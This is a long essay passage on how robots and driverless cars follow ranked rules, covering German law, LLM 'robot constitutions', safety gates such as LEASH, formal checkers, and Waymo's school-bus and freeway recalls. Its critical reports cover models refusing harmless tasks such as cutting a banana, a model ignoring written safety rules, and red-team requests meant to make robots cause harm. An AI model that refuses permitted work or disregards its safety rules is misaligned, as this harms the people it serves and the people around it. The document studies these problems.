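In a blog post with the same title, Winfield (2014) reported the results of 33 runs. The rescuer saved one of the two stand-ins in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, although it clearly had time to save one. Videos show it setting off towards one, turning towards the other almost at once, and reaching neither in time. Its software recalculated everything twice a second and kept no memory of its previous choice. It did better when small differences in starting position or timing happened to make it detect the danger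 to one stand-in first.

The team left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to decide which person matters more, but most of the damage came from the robot changing course. A robot that picked one person at random and kept going until that person was safe would probably have saved somebody in most of the 14 failed runs. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that the robots in an Asimov novel settle exact ties this way. Any planner that starts afresh several times a second could switch back and forth in the same way, including one with a carefully ranked list of rules.

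### German law on unavoidable harm

Germany has put part of the answer into legislation. In 2017 a government-appointed panel published its report, the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), which prepared the way for a 2021 law on driverless vehicles. The rules are now in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), and were still in force after an amendment in May 2026. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

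- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must take their importance into account, with human life as the highest priority.
- If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

The second requirement is a short ranking, under which a car that must hit either a parked van or a pedestrian should hit the van. The car can follow this ranking without moral reasoning. The third requirement forbids ranking people, so an engineer may not program the car to prefer a child to a pensioner or a doctor to a prisoner.

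A program can fail to comply even if it leaves out age and occupation. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring an unavoidable collision by the kinetic energy the car transfers to human bodies. Because a car is much heavier than a person, it carries the body along at roughly its own speed. At 8 m/s, it would transfer about 2,560 joules to an 80 kg adult and 640 joules to a 20 kg child. Applied literally, the formula would therefore steer the car towards the child, although age is not an input. Scoring the car's speed at impact, as the team did in their own collision test, avoids this.

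The Act does not settle whether a car may count people and steer towards the smaller group. This gap fits Kirchmair's (2023) reference, in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of such dilemmas. The duty to reduce harm suggests that a car may do this. The Ethics Commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable, according to Engineering News' *What's right and what's wrong in a world where machines drive us*. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, sets out an objection from human dignity, which forbids treating a person as a mere object or an interchangeable quantity. If the law lets algorithms decide between life and death, people could take this as approval of the idea that lives have unequal value.

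The Act is more definite about the double-parked van. If the car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must stop in the safest place possible. It then proposes manoeuvres to a human supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them, and the supervisor decides whether to approve one. If the supervisor instead orders a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the car must refuse. A German taxi could therefore use a ranking to work out that it should cross the line after the cyclists have passed, but it could only propose this to the supervisor.

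### How much a fixed ranking can settle

Supporters of fixed rankings argue that they keep moral reasoning out of the robot even when its rules conflict, because an engineer can work out what the robot will do from the ranking and the sensor readings. Winfield similarly told the electronics magazine Elektor that the rescuing robot cannot choose whether to behave ethically, because its programmers hard-wired its behaviour. Other people can also inspect a ranked list and object to its priorities before anyone gets hurt.

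Critics answer that no finite ranking of rules covers the cases that matter, so somebody must judge those cases when they arise. Nallur's worry about situations the designer did not foresee applies to rankings as much as to single rules.

A strict ranking of twelve rules covers every case in the sense that it can compare any two manoeuvres, even in a situation nobody imagined. But the program's bad answers look the same as its good ones. If no rule concerns a person trapped under the car, the program compares pulling over with standing still as if the person were not there.

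Supporters are right that a robot can handle conflicts between measurable rules without moral reasoning when nearly everyone would rank the rules the same way in nearly every case. For example, avoiding a collision matters more than staying behind a solid line, and a cyclist's safety matters more than a passenger's time. Most conflicts an autonomous taxi faces in a working day are probably of this kind.

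A robot can also handle many choices between lives without moral reasoning, even though these are the standard examples of moral difficulty. Dennis and Fisher point out that people disagree about the correct answer to such dilemmas, so nobody can prove that a machine will give it. But a legislature can decide that a car must not compare the people involved, and engineers can add a neutral tie-break such as braking in lane, which leaves the car no moral question to work out. Many people will dislike the result in a particular crash, but they would also dislike any other result.

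Critics are right about conflicts in which the proper order of the rules depends on facts outside the list. Suppose a hospital cart has stopped in a fire door because a patient is sitting within 1.5 metres of its path. The rule on patient clearance ranks above the rule on keeping the door free, so the cart stays there. This is ordinarily a nuisance that a nurse can sort out, but in a fire the open door could let smoke into a whole ward, and it would be better for the cart to pass the patient at walking pace or slower.

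The hospital can plan for this by connecting the cart to the fire alarm and having it rank its rules differently when the alarm sounds. A carmaker can likewise rank a police officer's directions above road markings. But the hospital can't add a condition for an emergency that nobody has thought of, or for smoke that has not yet set off the alarm.

If there is enough time in such a case, a person can make the judgement, as German law requires for the van. Otherwise the robot applies its ranking, and nobody makes a moral judgement about that case. A robot that could reason morally might do better then, but only if it recognised that the case was exceptional, and it could also override the ranking in ordinary cases where the ranking was right.

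## Robots that read their rules in ordinary language

Weng, Chen and Sun designed Legal Machine Language for robots that could not read a statute, a limitation few people in the field would have disputed in 2009. Roboticists said that year that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a machine, because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and reply that it no longer holds. A language model can now use a camera image to assess whether an action would break a rule written in English. Such models also plan robots' tasks, and in 2026 some began to control robot arms directly.

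The 2009 proposal's ban on abstract thought in robots would have ruled these planners out. Whether a language model interprets its limits in its own way depends on the job engineers give it. Suppose a hospital's rule is "keep emergency exits clear", and a nurse tells the cart to wait by the garden door. There are three possible designs:

1. With the model as judge, it reads the rule, looks at the door and decides whether waiting there would break the rule.
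2. With the model as proposer, it suggests a place to wait, and a formal checker compares that place with a list of exits that the hospital drew up beforehand.
3. With the model as translator, it reads the rule and a map of the ward and writes a constraint, such as "never stop within one metre of door 4", which a checker then enforces.

### The model as judge: robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers put at the start of a model's instructions. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated such lists automatically and built the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of test questions, to compare them.

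One set of test questions started from ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing head cameras. A model proposed a change that would make each scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The model then invented several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each. For example, picking up the chainsaw is fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. The model also wrote rules to stop a robot from following the bad instructions, such as never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. Another set of questions came from American hospital records of injuries. People voted on whether the actions in the questions were undesirable, which gave 1,140 human labels.

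A program assembled a constitution by going through the rules and adding each one only if it caused no ethical conflict and the list did not already cover it. A model then searched for situations in which a rule would have a bad result and amended the rule to fit them. For Asimov's first law, it identified life-saving surgery as such a situation and added wording about minimising harm. The amended law handles surgery better, but it also requires the robot to weigh one harm against another, which Weng, Chen and Sun wanted to avoid.

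The scores below are the share of answers that matched the human labels. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. For the middle column, the team reversed the model's idea of good and bad but still told it to follow its constitution, which shows how much of the result comes from the rules themselves.

| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ordinary test | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
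| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles from the AI company Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The team's main result is the 84.3 per cent in the last row, nearly 26 points above the model with no rules. Most of that gain comes from the test with reversed values. In the ordinary test the gain is about four points, and some of it may be luck, because the team compared 339 constitutions on the same questions and this one scored highest. However, the model did worse with the 32 unamended rules than with no rules, and ten rounds of amendment lowered the score of Asimov's laws in the ordinary test from 85.1 to 81.5 per cent.

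The highest ordinary score the team listed, 88.8 per cent, came from a two-line constitution that left nearly all the moral reasoning to the robot by relying on the model's own idea of a good person. With reversed values, the score fell to 61.3 per cent. Specific rules generally held up better. The team suggests this is because a model needs no view about goodness to apply a rule against leaving a fenced area. Constitutions that leave less moral reasoning to the robot tend to be long. The best list of 128 rules runs to about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel, and would be hard for a hospital committee to review.

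Even specific rules need some interpretation. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let somebody cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items, and it objected to cutting an egg because of a rule against harming living things. The team counted the banana as a failure of common sense and the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. Hart would have called both open texture, which Legal Machine Language was supposed to keep away from the robot.

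### Physical limits and the newer benchmarks

A successor, ASIMOV-2.0, tested whether models could follow the kind of rule that the 2009 proposal favours. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models written limits for a particular robot, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", then showed them a picture and asked them to point at the objects the robot could safely handle. The models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. One rule forbade a robot with a sensitive gripper to touch anything hot from friction, but a model pointed at the glowing part of a rope.

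The same generation of models was good at recognising danger in written descriptions. The three strongest correctly identified the most likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The models were good at the vague question of what might hurt somebody but bad at applying a plain limit, which is roughly the reverse of what Weng, Chen and Sun expected from machines. They struggled with the limit partly because a picture doesn't show what a box weighs. A force sensor in the robot's wrist could measure the weight, and a few lines of ordinary code could then apply the limit.

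Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on only 200 examples that went through the objects one by one, which brought its violation rate below that of every major model they had tested.

With ASIMOV-Agentic, launched in July 2026, DeepMind moved from testing models' answers to questions towards testing their conduct. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses tasks that break operating limits, stops the robot when a person comes too close or the hardware fails, withholds tasks the robot probably can't do, and asks a human when an instruction is unclear. DeepMind launched it alongside a new planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that this model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following written physical limits and detecting people nearby. It also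 halted a humanoid when somebody approached and resumed work once the area was clear.

A builder cannot treat these improvements in a model's judgement as a safety function. In a separate test of identifying when something happens in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, the new model was off by an average of 0.96 seconds, in which time the hospital cart travels 1.4 metres. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as a research feature and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. *ARC* (2026) adds that a benchmark of this kind tests a model's behaviour, but does not certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

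### Thirteen rules on a physical arm

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test of the judging design, and it used real hardware. General-purpose language models controlled a robot arm at a table, with silicone knives, fake liquids and a mannequin in place of a person. When they had no written safety rules, Claude Opus 5.5 put a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Neither movement involved a collision, so a program that checks only for collisions would have approved both.

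LEASH gives the planning model 13 safety rules in English and adds three "gates". At each gate, a second, faster model uses the same rules and the camera images to produce a safety score between 0 and 1. The first gate checks the task, the second checks each action before it starts, and the third checks again just before the gripper opens or the arm pours something. If the score is too low at the first gate, the task ends. If it is too low at either of the other two, the action is blocked and the planning model has to replan.

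On the physical arm, each planner attempted 13 tasks once with LEASH and once without it. The team counted a run as harmful if it was likely to cause damage, even when nothing broke. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each had between two and five harmful runs without LEASH and none with it. Grok 4.7's harmful runs fell from ten to five, and part of the remaining harm came from clumsy movement. Thirteen harmless runs are too few to rule out a harm rate as high as one in five, but the simulations were larger. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 11.2 per cent of 276 runs without LEASH and in none with it. The gates added less than 2 per cent to run time.

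The planners in the comparison runs had neither the rules nor the gates, so the experiment can't show which of the two reduced harm. One clue is that, in the simulations, Gemini 4 Argon still caused harm in 5.8 per cent of runs, partly because it seems to have ignored the written rules in some of them. In Lessig's terms, a rule in a prompt is therefore more like law than code, since the machine can fail to obey it. The gates constrain the robot somewhat as code would, but each gate depends on another model's assessment.

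That opinion is hard to reconcile with the 2009 condition. One of the 13 rules requires the robot to protect people from "harmful exposure" to the objects it handles, and another requires an "appropriate" orientation of sharp things. With LEASH, a model decides during the task what is harmful or appropriate in the scene. It gives a score without a reason, so an engineer with the code and the camera images cannot work out the answer without forming their own opinion. Most of the cases are morally easy, such as not dropping phones into water, but the robot is still doing something close to moral reasoning.

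The same judgement can make a robot too cautious. Two of the physical tasks were to move a cleaver around a hand and to place a small knife near a hand. None of the four better planners completed either task safely, with or without LEASH. In many runs the robot never began the movement, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation. A hospital might accept this inaction when a robot is handling a knife, but not when it has to pass a patient a cup.

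### The model as proposer: SANDRA

SANDRA, the driving system from Lin and colleagues that screens manoeuvres suggested by a language model, uses mathematics to make the final decision. A program first describes the traffic in words, including the lanes and the position and speed of each nearby vehicle. The language model then ranks three manoeuvres from best to worst. Each combines a change of speed with a choice of lane, for example "slow down and stay in lane".

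The program turns each manoeuvre into a temporal logic formula and joins it to three formal German traffic rules, on safe distance, needless braking and speed limits. It then uses reachability analysis to compute every position and speed that the car could reach at each moment of the next few seconds while carrying out the manoeuvre. It removes those that would overlap with another vehicle or break a rule. If none are left at some moment, the car cannot carry out the manoeuvre safely and lawfully, and the program checks the next one. If all three manoeuvres fail, the car follows a fail-safe plan, usually braking.

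In one example, the car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s and the user had told it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane, but after 2.4 seconds every position the car could reach overlapped with the predicted position of the vehicle ahead. The second choice, changing lane at the same speed, failed too. Slowing down in lane was safe from collision but didn't satisfy the traffic rules, because the car was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids unless there is a reason. The car therefore stopped under its fail-safe plan, which counts as a reason for braking abruptly.

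The tests on a simulated motorway compared SANDRA with DiLu, another system in which a language model drives but no formal checker verifies its choices. DiLu crashed in 23 of 90 runs. SANDRA had no crashes in 90 runs when it allowed for everything the other vehicles might do, within assumed limits on their movement. When it considered only their most likely paths, it crashed once, even with the traffic rules switched on. The proof that a choice is safe therefore depends on the assumptions about other drivers.

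With the traffic rules in the checker, the car spent about 26 per cent of the time in fail-safe braking, compared with 4 to 8 per cent without them, and covered 16 to 25 per cent less distance. This was partly because many runs started with the car already too close to the one in front. But the car avoided collisions and obeyed all three rules in about two thirds of the time steps, about twice DiLu's share.

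Lin and colleagues also tried writing the three rules into the model's instructions in plain language. This made only a slight difference in tests on recorded traffic, so they relied on the formal versions to enforce the law. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) found a similar problem in a system that directs several robots. Giving the language model a register of the robots' real skills raised the share of planned steps that matched a real skill from 51 to 96 per cent. But the system sent 23 per cent of faulty steps to the robots when it had no gate to enforce the limits, and none when it had one. The test had few fault scenarios, so the gate's true success rate could be as low as 68 per cent.

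This design meets the 2009 condition because the checker passes only manoeuvres that satisfy its formulas, even if the language model reasons about ethics, misinterprets the traffic or reports a vehicle that isn't there. The model isn't necessary for safety. GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds on average to answer, during which a car at 7.7 m/s travels 43 metres, and the check took 0.03 seconds. Checking all twelve possible manoeuvres without a language model was faster than waiting for GPT-4o. The model ranks the manoeuvres sensibly and can take an instruction such as "drive faster". A smaller model on a local computer, trained on recorded driving, did this in 0.67 seconds.

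The checker's weakness is that it enforces only the rules somebody has formalised. SANDRA's three rules would let the car drive through a deep puddle beside a bus queue. A checker with rules about force and distance would have let the phone go into the water on Zhu and colleagues' table. An engineer can add a rule about phones and liquids, then one about milk and power strips, but a household contains too many such pairs for anyone to list.

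### The model as translator

The translating design is meant to combine the breadth of written rules with the reliability of a checker. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2026) built one such system, RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. One language model plans the robot's task. A second model reads a short list of general safety rules and a description of the robot's surroundings, then writes temporal logic constraints that apply the rules to the objects and places described. A program checks the plan against these constraints. If they conflict, the program searches for a plan that satisfies the constraints and departs as little as possible from what the user wanted.

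The team tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a physical wheeled robot, using requests designed to make the robot do harm. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent, without reducing its performance on safe plans. That is a large improvement, but one failure in forty would still be far too many if RoboGuard were the only protection around patients.

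In RoboGuard, the model that translates the rules does some moral reasoning, although the checker does none. If a rule tells the robot not to harm people, the model has to decide which places and actions in the scene could harm somebody. If it leaves one out, the checker correctly enforces an incomplete list. GPT-4.1 also made frequent errors when it translated German road-marking rules into code. A lawyer could correct that code at a desk, but a robot that translates its rules as it enters a room acts on the translation before anyone has read it.

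Even so, a builder can inspect this design more easily than a model that only gives scores. The translation is a short list of formulas, so an engineer can see afterwards that the robot treated door 4 as an exit and the garden door as an ordinary door. A person can also check the formulas for fixed objects beforehand. The hospital could have the model translate the rules for each ward whenever the map changes, and a staff member could approve the list before the cart uses it. People would then have decided in advance whether the garden door counts as an exit, as the 2009 condition requires. Staff can't check a translation in advance for a patient who has just fallen in the corridor, so the cart still needs a fixed rule, a working sensor and a direct connection to the brakes to protect her.

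## Checking legal rules in service: driverless taxis

Proofs and tests before release cover only the situations that engineers thought to model, so someone still has to check that a robot follows its rules in service. Driverless taxis probably offer the best public record of such checks. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, must report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports.

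That record includes a rule that Waymo's taxis broke repeatedly, although it is among the clearest in traffic law. In Texas, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its stop signals on must stop and remain stopped. Cameras can detect the flashing red lights and the extended stop arm, waiting is nearly always safe, and the legislature has already weighed the delay against the danger to children.

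### The Atlanta video and the Austin cameras

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. A phone video spread online, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and says similar incidents had probably happened before. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there.

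The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own bus-camera recordings. The district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Its bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo, but FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the recordings showed 20 illegal passes since August. In one case, a taxi drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a district statement quoted by GovTech.

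Waymo's monitoring had found at least one violation, also on 22 September, but the public learned of the problem from a bystander's phone and from cameras meant for human drivers. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman advises other companies to ask how they would find out about such behaviour before it appeared on social media.

### Two rules in the wrong order

Waymo gave the cause in a recall report filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include school buses. While a car waited for a bus, the software sometimes classified the car as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove it on to clear the way. The rule against obstructing priority vehicles wrongly took precedence over the rule to stay stopped for the bus.

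The feature already existed, but it began to cause violations with a software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Neither rule had to change for the violations to begin, because a new way of supplying facts to one rule was enough to make the cars break the other.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. A week later, in an email published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin and whether it planned a recall. On 2 December Waymo decided to issue one, which involved only paperwork because all 3,067 cars already had the new software.

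This explanation may not cover every incident. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September or later. Austin's list was longer and began in August, before most cars had the new release. Some of the difference may be violations that didn't lead to a citation. But according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said it had collected data on different light patterns with the district, which suggests that the cars may also have had trouble recognising the signals.

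### More violations after the fix

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo that was the first oncoming vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

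In this case, the car stopped correctly, then started again because a person gave it false information. Asking a human is often the best remedy when a robot's rules don't cover a situation, but this question was factual, and the car's cameras could have helped check the answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so Waymo might not compare badly with human drivers.

Education Week (2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 violations by late January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that investigators added another from 25 March. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified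 happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes this reply and adds that the agency's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential and that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

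Most of the violations could have come after the fix even if it greatly reduced their rate, because the fault lasted about two months and the query came nearly a year later. Suppose the fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses in each school week. If it commits 20 violations in the 8 weeks before a fix and 30 in the 32 weeks after it, 60 per cent of the violations come after the fix, but the rate falls from one in 400 encounters to about one in 1,070. The fix would have helped, but it would still have been inadequate because the cars broke the law 30 times after it.

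Waymo's reply has a similar gap. The months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it. To judge either statement, a reader would need to know how many times the cars encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA had asked Waymo for this number for every vehicle in December 2025, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

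### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem with roadworks. In six events in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first fault is a failure of grounding, and the second is another wrong ranking. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

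*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another taxi then tried to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide.

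On 19 November Waymo filed a recall over closed lanes, which Rivers says covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. It had no software fix yet, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. That makes journeys longer, but it is a sound response when a builder cannot yet make a rule work, because the cars avoid the situations where the rule applies.

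### Why an officer is harder to code than a traffic light

Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a taxi obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

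Software can follow a traffic light more easily than an officer's gestures, because the light stands in a fixed place that a map can record and keeps showing one of a few signals with settled meanings. An officer can stand anywhere and may be waving to the driver in the next lane. The gesture lasts a second or two, but the duty to obey it lasts longer, so the software has to remember the gesture after a lorry has blocked the view.

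An officer's signal also overrides posted rules. The builder has to rank it above the traffic light, so software that misreads a gesture can send the car through a red light it has correctly detected. The signal counts only if the person giving it has authority. A camera can detect a uniform or a reflective vest, but neither proves that the wearer is a police officer. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, raises the case of someone who is not an officer waving a taxi through a red light.

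A builder can settle much of this in advance, because some mistakes are more dangerous than others. A taxi that stops for an impostor usually loses a little time, but one that enters a junction on an impostor's signal may hit somebody. The car could therefore obey anyone's signal to stop, but obey a signal to go only from a person it has identified as an officer, and only if the way is clear. It could also stay stopped until the officer signals it to go or a remote assistant confirms that the officer has left. The car needs a memory and a detector to follow these rules, but no moral judgement. Pranksters could hold up taxis with false signals, as they already can by standing in front of them.

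The rolling roadblock that the taxi tried to overtake is harder to anticipate. One or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them while crews clear the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of this before moving to California, but used common sense, slowed down and stayed behind the police. A builder can forbid the car to pass a police vehicle that is weaving with its lights on, but a builder who doesn't know about the manoeuvre will probably learn about it from an incident. Hogan expects Waymo to solve such problems "recall by recall", which would make public roads part of the test programme.

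### Tesla's rolling stop

Waymo did not intend any of these violations. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars over a violation that it had programmed. The law requires a complete stop at an all-way stop sign, but a "rolling stop" feature in Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta software, which required a driver to supervise, let the car pass the sign at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The feature worked only if certain conditions were met, including that the software had detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.

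With this feature, Tesla made its own exception to a public rule, although many human drivers roll through empty junctions and an engineer could argue that the feature added little risk. Testing the software against Tesla's specification would not have exposed the problem, because the software did what the specification required. A regulator could have found it by comparing the specification with the law, or by watching cars at a few stop signs, and Tesla could remove it completely by switching the feature off.

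Comparing Waymo's rules with the law would probably not have revealed the school-bus fault, because the two rules involved, to wait for a bus and to keep out of its way, are both reasonable. The fault appeared only when a particular prediction made them conflict. A checker therefore needs the written rules to find deliberate departures from the law, and records of actual driving to find accidental ones.

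### What a low crash rate leaves out

Waymo's overall safety figures are very good. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Rivers cites the company's figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it also said that it had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Even if these figures are somewhat generous, they are a strong argument for letting the taxis operate.

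Crash rates can't show that the taxis obey the school-bus rule. Waymo's recall report lists no collisions from the fault, so those violations added nothing to the crash rate. Encounters with buses are also a tiny part of all driving. If the fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses a week and each encounter covers 50 metres of road, that is 31 miles out of two million, or less than 0.002 per cent. The cars could therefore break the rule at every bus for months with little effect on the average crash rate.

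Even if cars often broke the rule, one would expect no collisions for a while, because the rule guards against a rare event, a child stepping out from behind the bus as a car passes. If one illegal pass in 2,000 hits a child, 50 illegal passes have a 97.5 per cent chance of hitting nobody. The files that Waymo (2025) listed for its safety website cover miles, crashes and comparisons with benchmarks, which are not enough to calculate how often a car passes a bus illegally.

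A taxi can be much safer than a human driver overall and still have a fault near school buses, so the violations do not refute the crash figures. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a company says that its cars pass a stopped school bus illegally in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. If *p* is the true rate of violations and encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* encounters is:

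```
(1 − p)^n
```

To support the claim with 95 per cent confidence, the checker needs enough encounters that a car with a rate of one in 10,000 would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. Setting *p* to 0.0001 and the chance of a clean record to 0.05 gives *n* = 29,956, or about 30,000. For a small rate, dividing 3 by the rate gives about the same number, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

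This test is hard to pass. A fleet whose true rate is one in 20,000, twice as good as the claim, would still commit at least one violation in 30,000 encounters about 78 per cent of the time. The checker can allow some violations in exchange for a longer test:

| Violations allowed | Encounters needed to support "fewer than one in 10,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
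| 3 | about 77,500 |

The checker has to choose the row before the test starts. A company that is allowed to restart the count after every violation, without changing anything, will eventually get a run without violations by luck.

A single test car that meets ten buses a day would need 3,000 school days, or more than 16 years, to meet 30,000 buses. A fleet of 3,000 taxis that each meet one bus per school day would need only ten days, so the evidence has to come mostly from the fleet. At one violation per 10,000 encounters, however, the same fleet would break the law about once every three school days, and statistics can't determine whether that is acceptable.

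The count applies only to the software release and the mix of conditions tested. A change in prediction in Waymo's August 2025 release caused violations, so 30,000 clean encounters with the previous release would have been little evidence about the new one. In Waymo's account of the Atlanta case, a car came out of a driveway beside the bus. If 1 per cent of encounters are of that kind, 30,000 encounters include 300 of them. Even with no violations, those 300 support only a rate below one in 100 for such encounters.

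### Logs and tests to demand

NHTSA's request of December 2025 is a good model for the records. It asks for the software version in each incident, video from at least 30 seconds before a violation until 30 seconds after it, the car's planned paths, its predictions of what others would do, and any contact with remote assistance. A checker should ask for the following:

- **Every encounter**, including those in which the car obeyed the rule, sorted by software version, place and type of situation.
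- **The facts the software used**, such as whether it had classified the vehicle as a school bus and the stop arm as extended, and which rule took precedence.
- **The full exchange with any remote assistant**, with the images the assistant saw and the time taken to answer.
- **An independent count.** If the software doesn't recognise a bus, its log will not record an encounter. Cameras on the buses can supply a second list. If they show 20 violations and the company's log contains 15 of them, the log is probably missing about a quarter.

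The company should also rerun its recorded bus encounters in simulation before each release, even when the release doesn't involve buses. It should stage difficult cases on a test track, including a bus across a driveway, a stop arm behind a lorry, and an officer who disappears behind a van mid-signal. It should also deliberately give the system false information. For example, a tester could answer "No" to the question from Austin while the stop arm is plainly out, and the car should stay where it is until a second person has checked.

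## Who decides what the code requires, and who answers for it

The Texas legislature wrote the rule about stopping for school buses, but Waymo's engineers decided how it ranked against the company's other rules. No public body in Texas had to approve the faulty ranking or the corrected one. When a robot makes no moral judgements, engineers like these have already made them, often without anyone outside the company knowing.

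### Laws on, by and in robots

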